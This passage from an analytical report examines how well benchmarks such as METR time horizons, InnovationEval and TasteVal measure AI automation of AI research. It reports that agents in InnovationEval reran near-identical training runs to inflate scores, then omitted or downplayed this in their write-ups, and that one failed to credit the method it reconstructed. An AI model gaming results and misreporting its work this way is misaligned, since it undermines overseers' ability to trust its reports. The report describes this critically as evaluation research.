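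Lupidi and colleagues also warn that language models often memorise benchmark solutions from their training data. They call their own benchmark uncontaminated. This seems optimistic because results for its tasks were published between 2020 and 2025, and newer models may well have been trained on them.

### Reading returns from a score curve

If the designers save the best score so far at regular intervals, they can plot it against hours worked. The slope shows how much another hour adds, so the plot is a returns-to-labour curve for one small problem. A curve that is still steep at the eight-hour limit means the person or agent was still making progress. Curves for people and agents can cross, so a claim that one beats the other holds only for a particular time budget.

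However, someone who works for 24 hours instead of eight usually also has the chip for 24 hours instead of eight, so labour and research compute both triple, which has the same effect on research input whatever σ is. The curve therefore measures the return to labour and compute together and cannot be used to estimate how well one replaces the other. To isolate labour, the designers would have to fix the total number of GPU-hours and vary only the working time.

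The comparison between people and agents is better controlled, because both can run their experiments on the same chip for the same time. But an hour of an agent's labour is hard to equate with an hour of a person's, because the agent may write far more code in that time, and a company can make it faster or slower by changing the hardware that runs it.

An agent's time budget can also be split into several attempts. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem in two hours, four independent two-hour attempts have a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance of producing at least one solution. Whether a single eight-hour attempt would do better depends on how the agent's chances change as it works. If it has the same 30% chance in every two-hour stretch until it succeeds, the long attempt also succeeds 76% of the time. Restarting is better if the agent tends to get stuck on a bad approach, because its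 chances then fall with time, but worse if it needs the early hours to understand the problem, because its chances then rise and restarting loses that understanding.

An agent's curve can therefore look different depending on how the evaluators spend the budget. Its score might rise steadily over 32 hours divided into many short attempts, but level off after four hours in a single attempt. Both curves are valid, but a forecaster who wants to know the return to more agent labour should use the curve produced by the best available way of spending the budget.

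Making several attempts helps only if someone can tell which one worked. A benchmark's scoring program makes this easy, but a team choosing a recipe for a full-scale training run has no such program. Noise makes the choice harder. If 16 attempts are equally good and their normally distributed scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. An evaluator who reports that score without retesting that attempt will attribute a chance gain to labour.

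### Why a score is hard to turn into an elasticity

An output elasticity compares percentage changes, so it needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which most benchmark scores lack. Suppose an agent on the SICK task reaches a correlation of 0.80, and 0.84 with four times the working time. This 5% rise gives an elasticity of ln(1.05)/ln(4), or 0.035, which makes additional work look almost worthless.

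To combine its tasks, AIRS-Bench rescales the scores so that 0 is the weakest valid solution and 1 is the best published human result. Suppose the weakest solution scored 0.70 and the rescaling is linear. The agent's lead over that solution then rises from 0.10 to 0.14, a 40% increase, and the elasticity becomes 0.24. This is seven times the elasticity from the raw scores, even though the agent did the same work, because the rescaled scores are measured from the weakest solution instead of from a raw score of zero.

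A score measured in resources would avoid this. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible, is scored on training time. On fixed hardware, halving that time doubles algorithmic efficiency, which is the output in the idea-production equation. Lupidi and colleagues list a benchmark with 76 tasks drawn from the contest. However, a saving on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

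### Time horizons

To give tasks a common unit, METR measures them by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a common scale for models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. Individual benchmarks could not provide one because they saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them.

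According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks come from three collections: RE-Bench, a broader set of software problems called HCAST, and a set of small computer tasks called SWAA. Models attempt each task about eight times. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR typically had about four attempts by software engineers at each of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the human time. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

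METR then fits a curve for each model. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is:

ln[p/(1−p)] = α − β · log₂ t

Here α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is 2^(α/β). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β is 0.6. For an 80% success rate, the right-hand side must equal ln(4), or about 1.39, so the task must be shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/0.6), or about 5. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about eight hours.

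In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon even if it is no worse at easy ones. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Accurate 80% horizons matter a lot for research labour because an agent that fails half the time needs close supervision.

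The formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting a curve instead of a straight line, and the curve predicted results on held-out tasks better. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about two and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both gains are tenfold.

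GPT-4 has an estimated horizon of four minutes, so the first gains by later models fell within this easy range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* bases its estimate of the return for capability on the average doubling time since 2023. This weakens the estimate, because some of the early doublings were easy and later ones may be harder. However, the trend has not slowed now that models are well past 30 minutes.

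### From five hours to a working week

Horizons grew very quickly in 2026, and the tasks soon became too easy to measure them well. Cotra (2026) describes this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

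| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is over a year of progress, so the estimate could hardly distinguish the new model from its predecessor or its successors. Cotra says the interval was so wide because there were few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses.

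The estimates also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. When a model fails almost no tasks, there is little data to fit the curve to, so the estimate depends more on the assumptions.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) introduced its enlarged task suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raises the implied growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold a year. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable trend curves fit the results from this suite about equally well but give very different forecasts.

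In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which the human completion times are estimates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on the new suite that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be at the upper end of Cotra's January forecast, though the tasks have changed since then.

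Longer tasks reduce saturation, but their human baselines take a great deal of expert time. Four attempts at a one-week task take 160 hours. A set of 20 such tasks would need 3,200 hours, nearly six times as much as all the attempts in RE-Bench, and some of those attempts would fail and give no usable completion time. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, tasks of this length will be too easy within a year. METR understandably fell back on estimates of how long a person would take, so the horizons of the best models now depend heavily on somebody's judgement.

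Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its own researchers' work, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Both difficulties apply to choosing a research direction.

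These results fit the weak-links picture, but they provide little evidence about how long the weakness will last. We can't tell from a count of zero useful designs whether the models came close, or whether the latest models came closer than earlier ones. Philosophy marking is also limited evidence about choosing experiments, for which there are more direct tests.

### How long do the tasks really take people?

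METR treats each human completion time as exact, although it usually comes from a handful of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on November 29, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doing so widened the confidence intervals for the time horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

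Errors in the recorded task times should not change the growth rate of models' horizons if they affect short and long tasks alike. If every task takes people twice as long as recorded, for example, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The horizons themselves are far less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon could then be 17 or 92 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about four months of progress, so it makes little difference to a forecast of when the horizon will reach a given length, but a great deal of difference to an estimate of what a model's work is worth today.

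METR's recorded times are probably too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts and leaves out people who worked for hours and then failed or gave up. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises the time horizons by 28–47%.

Lack of context has the opposite effect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the engineers METR times, known as baseliners, know much less about the work than a professional doing it as part of a job, so the recorded times are probably too long. Someone who wrote a company's training code may fix in an hour a problem that takes a newcomer a day, most of it spent reading. If insiders are five times as fast, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to eight hours of an insider's labour. The difference in speed surely varies from task to task, and these data do not include it.

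The measured growth trend would be too slow if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. The times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, making the horizons of recent models too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without data on who attempted which tasks, and has asked METR for it.

### From a horizon to researcher uplift

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not be enough to calculate how much faster a researcher works with the model, because that also depends on how long the output takes to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take the researcher eight hours, and the agent succeeds half the time. The researcher spends an hour checking the result and does the whole job by hand if the agent has failed. The expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, an uplift of 1.6. If checking takes four hours, the expected time is eight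 hours and the agent saves no time on average. With one hour of checking and an 80% success rate, the uplift is 3.1.

Time horizons exclude the effort of checking the agent's work, because a scoring program does the checking. They also exclude the time the agent takes. METR makes a similar point in its note on the measure's limits. To calculate uplift, one would need to know how long people take to do tasks of different lengths with help from models with different horizons. Finding out would require much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

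Work inside companies may also be harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Companies have also built private benchmarks, including Google DeepMind's internal RE-Bench, which has 74 tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the risks of the company's latest model, also considers the company's research as a whole. It finds that AI is automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but is not significantly accelerating the research from end to end. Rapid gains on timed tasks are compatible with that finding if those tasks were not what limited the pace of research.

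## Tests of open-ended research and choice of experiments

Most timed benchmarks give an agent a number to improve and a program that calculates it. Researchers at AI companies usually have to come up with an idea, decide which experiments would test it, and work out whether the results mean anything. In 2026 several groups tried to measure these abilities, and their results look contradictory. Agents did badly when they had to invent a new training method, but the best agents beat human experts at choosing experiments.

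### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can make a discovery comparable to the one in a recent paper it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October.

The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning on coding problems makes a whole attempt more or less likely depending on whether the program passed its tests. A failed test often produces an error message, which ordinary training does not use. SDPO runs the model over its own attempt a second time with the error message included, which gives better predictions of what should have come at each point. Training then adjusts the model to make those predictions without the message. The model therefore gets a correction for every token instead of a single pass-or-fail signal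 for the whole attempt.

Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Only Sol achieved any improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, its gain was 35% of SDPO's. But Sol's method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%. The lower figure matters more for software progress, because a method that needs much longer training uses up some of the compute that better methods are supposed to save.

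Both agents also inflated their results. When they were struggling to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both models recognised this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's staff excluded the false gains, but had to check every result to find them. A company that used these agents would have to pay for the same checking.

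Newer models came out before Epoch finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent, using a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not credit SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of these agents matched the original result.

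Some agents knew the idea and still failed, so at least part of the shortfall must lie in making an idea work. Fable 5.1 failed in a way that is familiar in research, where a negative first result can mean either that the idea is bad or that the code has a mistake, and the researcher has to judge which.

InnovationEval is limited by having only one target paper. An agent that could match one such paper in five would be extremely valuable to a company, yet it would have an 80% chance of failing on a single randomly chosen paper. Epoch also chose a paper that had succeeded, and there is no human baseline. A team of good researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours to invent something as useful as SDPO from scratch would quite possibly fail too. The 15% therefore measures Sol against one successful paper rather than against a typical researcher.

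### Withheld methods and hidden scores

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built an earlier benchmark, *ResearchGym*, from five papers that had won recognition at 2025 conferences. They removed the new method from each paper's code but left the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the new method had been compared with. When they put the new methods back, they reproduced the published scores with small deviations, so the tasks were solvable.

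An agent based on GPT-5 had up to 24 hours on one GPU for each run. It beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its scores levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues attributed the failures to impatience, poor time management, overconfidence in weak hypotheses, trouble coordinating parallel experiments, and the limit on how much text the model could take in at once.

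The one successful run also beat the published method, which explains a model's predictions about time series. The agent attempted each task three times, succeeding once on one task and never in 12 attempts on the other four. The 95% confidence interval for the overall success rate runs from 0.2% to 32%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the benchmark is better evidence of how unreliable agents were then than of what they can do now.

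FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences presented on November 19, tests current models without showing them how they will be scored. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), it has 25 research problems, such as pretraining a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter should change. Agents have 12 hours, access to H100 chips, and collections of papers and datasets. They must devise their own measure of progress and decide how far to trust it. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of five models, with an average normalised score of 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No model reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. However, Radar Digital reports no scores for people, and that level may be out of reach for researchers too.

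*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test with no numerical score. Agents worked for six days, with thousands of dollars' worth of compute, on the questions behind two unpublished conference submissions, and the submissions' authors reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the reviewers rejected both papers. The agents were poor at getting out of dead ends and at judging what was worth publishing. A second model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways. Using unpublished work helps avoid contamination, but two cases are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge other approaches harshly.

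### Choosing experiments with a fixed coding agent

An agent can fail any of these tests for many reasons, so the results are weak evidence about any one skill. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research judgement, or "taste", into strategic taste (choosing the problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to attack it). It argues that researchers with better taste learn more from each GPU-hour because they pick the right experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures tactical taste.

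TasteVal has eight tasks in areas such as selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and modelling human preferences. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results without advice or interpretation. Another model rejects any description so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. The cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours have passed.

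Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret to prevent contamination, but they published a similar one. The researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and both languages count equally towards the score. The researcher has to decide how many times to include the same Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the Chinese ones, and checking each guess takes a training run. Developers face the same kind of decision when they choose a data mixture for a real model.

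The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their field, then worked with the same coding agent and budgets as the models. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

| Researcher | Compute efficiency | Final score |
|---|---|---|
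| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). One of its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

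### How the efficiency figure is calculated

An expert's run and a model's run rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run. If an expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 GPU-hours and a model passed 1.0 after 20, the model's efficiency is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes at 0.8 after 40 GPU-hours and the expert passed 0.8 after 10, the model's efficiency is 10/40, or 0.25. Each model's overall efficiency is a geometric mean, first over six runs of each task and then over the tasks.

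This method counts the weaker run's whole budget, even if it stopped improving early. If the expert in the first example had already reached 1.0 after 25 hours and gained nothing afterwards, the model would still get a 2, although 25/20, or 1.25, would more fairly describe how quickly the two reached that score. Hours without improvement probably don't explain much of the lead, however. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated everything with smaller budgets, from 10 hours upwards, the figure for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4.

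The baseline compares a model's average run with the best of two or more experts, so Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert would be larger than the table suggests.

The figure of 2.3 is also partly indirect. Jaffe and Sherburn measured Opus 5.5 against the earlier Opus 5.0, then converted the result into expert units using other models that they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, so its figure is based on the other seven. The wide confidence interval reflects most of this uncertainty, and the claim that Opus 5.5 at least matches the experts is much safer than the exact multiple.

 

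Compute efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final scores double about every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace. The shape of the score curves can explain the difference. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 in 10 hours and needs another 30 to reach 1.0. A model that finishes at 0.9 has an efficiency of 0.25, and one that finishes at 1.0 has an efficiency of 1, so an 11% higher score quadruples the efficiency. The reduction in compute is real for anyone who wants that score, but the faster trend may partly reflect models reaching the flat part of the curve, rather than judgement improving faster.

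### How far judgement can replace compute

TasteVal bears directly on the dispute over compute bottlenecks because it holds the result and the coding fixed, varies the quality of judgement, and records how much compute each researcher needs. It measures something close to how well brilliance substitutes for compute, which Whitfill and Wu had conceded they could not determine from ten years of hiring data.

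If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, extra labour can at most double research input. That ceiling is proportional to compute. If better choice of experiments makes each GPU-hour as productive as 2.3 GPU-hours used by an expert, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4.6 with no additional chips. A company short of compute could therefore still speed up a great deal by improving its researchers' judgement.

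TasteVal does not provide an estimate of σ, however, because there is no unit for how much more labour Opus 5.5 supplies than an expert. Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments comes closer. They ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, and then in a setup that made it keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Efficiency rose at each step. The last step multiplied efficiency by 1.38 and cost 53% more, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

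On one chip, the extra thinking costs roughly $140 a run and saves about 11 of the 40 GPU-hours, or $28 at Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour. A company would do better to rent the chip for longer. But if each experiment needed 1,000 chips and the gain were the same, the same $140 would save about $28,000. TasteVal doesn't include large experiments, where judgement is worth most.

There is also a limit to how much compute good judgement can save on a given problem, because someone has to run the winning experiment at least once. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, or one for every 1.7 GPU-hours. If the winning experiment is of average length, a researcher with perfect foresight would be about 24 times as efficient as an expert who needed all 40 GPU-hours. At the current pace, models would reach that limit in about ten months. The limit is higher for problems that take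 experts much longer.

Models are still far from predicting experimental results perfectly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and the earlier results. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the minimum that random variation in training allows. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of that gap until October 2030. Some of the gain in efficiency has probably come from persistence rather than better foresight. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

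Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into two forecasting models, in what they call naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate without limit rises from 51% to 88%. In the other model, by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 15% to research effort. Experiment choice has recently improved by about 15% per point, but this raises only the part of research effort that comes from experiments. If AI directed all research, acceleration would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending. A company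 with OpenAI's 2024 budget would exceed that limit, because OpenAI spent more on research compute than on salaries that year.

### Why InnovationEval and TasteVal disagree

An agent in InnovationEval has to do everything from the first idea to the final result, whereas TasteVal supplies the problem, the score and a competent programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran TasteVal with Opus 4.8 doing both the research and the coding. Its efficiency was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the roles were separated, a difference well within the margin of error. Coding therefore did not hold agents back on TasteVal's small tasks, which is evidence against the general explanation that current models have good judgement but poor execution. Coding may well hold agents back in InnovationEval, where even those that knew about SDPO could not reproduce its gains.

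Invention is a clearer difference. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions by originality. Neither these nor about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained a component new to the literature. But the experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. TasteVal rewards people and models for combining known methods well, which was not enough to match SDPO.

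The quality of feedback matters too. TasteVal's scoring is quick and has little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric and the validation data on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had seen the metric, but the drop is consistent with the poor results on FrontierML. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Skipping repeats does little harm when scores are precise, but in InnovationEval the noise was large enough for agents to present chance gains as progress.

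TasteVal's results may not carry over well to a frontier company. Its experiments run one at a time on a single chip, so an efficiency of 2 means finishing in half the time, not with half as many chips. Companies run many experiments at once, and someone who plans 100 of them in parallel can't use the result of one to design the next. TasteVal also barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, so it doesn't measure hybrid labour.

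TasteVal also does not test the choice of problem. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer, by having models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred answers 77% of the time. However, TASTE scores models on whether they agree with experts' preferences, not on whether they pick the proposal that would have worked.

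## How benchmark tasks compare with the work of training frontier models

Choosing between research proposals, which TASTE tests, is a small part of what AI researchers do. To see how much of the job benchmarks cover, we need a list of its tasks, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at one. It follows O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's closest match to an AI researcher is the computer and information research scientist, whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. That could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch's list is much more detailed, with more than 60 tasks in six phases.

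### Which phases the benchmarks cover

The table places the main benchmarks in Epoch's phases. Some placements are debatable, since a task like InnovationEval's involves nearly every phase.

| Phase | Work it includes | Benchmarks that test it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and chips | TASTE | Very thin |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | InnovationEval, ResearchGym, TasteVal | Partial |
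| Build | Code and datasets | RE-Bench, AIRS-Bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench | Good for small programs |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | None directly | Almost none |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, other people's work | TasteVal, FrontierML, PaperBench | Partial |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The six-day test that ended in written papers | Very thin |

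Build is the part of the work that benchmarks cover best, because code is easy to score. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), for example, has 19 tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun. In each task, an agent gets the code behind one record, sometimes with hints about the next improvement, and has to reproduce that improvement. People have already chosen the improvement and shown that it works before the agent starts.

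Benchmarks cover the Run category worst. It includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service for users reliable. Agents in benchmarks launch their own short jobs, but they never have to fix a training run that goes wrong weeks after it starts.

Epoch also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. Most benchmarks test only whether an agent can work at level 5, so an agent that works at level 3 may fail the test and still save a researcher a lot of time.

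The ratings are Epoch's own judgements, and it warns that some tasks may disappear instead of being automated. For instance, AI researchers might not need to write memos for each other. The share of tasks AI can do is therefore only a rough guide to how much labour it can replace.

### How the differences bias estimates of returns

Benchmark tasks differ from the real work even in the phases they cover, and most of the differences make labour look more productive than it would be at a company.

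Benchmark experiments are tiny. A whole TasteVal run used only about $100 of computing, so testing another idea was cheap compared with an expert's time. At a company, a single experiment may need a thousand chips. The direction of the resulting bias depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The table shows how much a 1% rise in labour adds to research input under a CES function with equal weights, where compute is measured by the number of experiments it pays for.

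| Experiments relative to labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as plentiful | 0.91% | 0.24% |
| Equal | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| A tenth as plentiful | 0.09% | 0.76% |

If benchmarks resemble the top row and companies the bottom row, applying the benchmark's figure to a company would overstate the return to labour tenfold when σ is 0.5 and understate it threefold when σ is 2. Correcting this bias requires knowing σ, which outsiders don't.

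Feedback also comes much faster on benchmarks than in frontier training, so benchmarks exaggerate the value of thinking quickly. Suppose a researcher spends an hour planning an experiment that takes an hour to run. An agent that plans ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 2 hours to 1.1, so it completes 82% more experiments in the same time. If planning takes 40 hours and the run takes two weeks, the cycle falls only from 376 hours to 340, and the agent completes 11% more. Full training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Agents can plan other experiments while they wait, but without knowing the result of the first.

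Most benchmarks also supply the metric, so every attempt shows whether the last change helped. Researchers often first have to work out what to measure. TasteVal's trial with a hidden metric was too noisy to be conclusive, but supplying the metric seems very likely to bias results in the agents' favour.

Benchmark tasks also tend to involve less code than frontier development. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. Agents do better on small, self-contained programs, so their benchmark scores overstate what they could do inside a company. The human baseline understates what employees can do, because it comes from people new to the code. Both errors make agents look like better replacements for staff than they are. However, an agent at a company can ask a colleague for help, while an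 agent taking a benchmark usually works alone.

Benchmarks hardly test coordination between teams. Someone who multiplies one agent's gain by the number of agents a company can run assumes that λ, the exponent for losses from working in parallel, equals 1. If λ is 0.4, a thousandfold increase in research input speeds up progress only about 16-fold.

Failed runs do little harm on a benchmark, because the scoring program keeps the best attempt, so the score doesn't measure how often an agent's changes fail. In a training run the size of Olmo 3's, a lost day costs about $61,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Suppose an agent proposes changes to a 13-week training run, where a good change saves 2% of the computing and a bad one wastes a week, or 7.7%. If one change in ten is bad, the average change saves about 1%. If three in ten are bad, the average change wastes about 0.9%, and the company would be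 better off without the agent unless someone checks its work.

The main bias towards understating what agents contribute comes from testing them alone, which leaves out what they add when they work with people. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, five participants said they would rather measure productivity gains for researchers who use AI tools. Six predicted that systems able to solve the evaluations under discussion would significantly automate AI research, and some descriptions of their work suggested that such systems might take over half of researchers' current hours. Two were more sceptical because research relies on harder and more open-ended tasks.

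### How agents do on real requests

OpenAI has studied the tasks its own researchers give to agents. Unlike benchmark tasks, these involve a codebase, colleagues and vague goals.

In September, OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using Epoch's classification. Every category had grown since January. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown notably by September. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Output is a poor measure of value because an agent may write thousands of lines of code to carry out a decision that can be stated in one sentence.

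OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether the agents had succeeded or failed at each task. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the judging agent could not establish, and grouped the rest by how long they would probably have taken a person.

Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier can't determine the outcome of 30% of tasks, and 46% of the others succeed. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The uncertain tasks are unlikely to be typical, since it is easier to tell whether an agent fixed a crashed job than whether it made progress on a research idea. The classifier could also misjudge a task if the agent misreports its results, as agents in InnovationEval did.

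OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two task lengths.

| Estimated time for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures give a rough time horizon if each group is placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and METR's curve is drawn through the two points. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the March figure lies well outside the measured range. But on METR's latest tasks, the best models have a horizon of around a working week, about 18 times the October figure,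 and errors in the fit are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

People intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before OpenAI's September report. If that was also true in March, when agents completed 13% of these tasks alone, they must have completed more than 26% in total, including those where people helped. The total is more useful to a company, because an agent that needs a five-minute correction during a six-hour task still saves most of that time.

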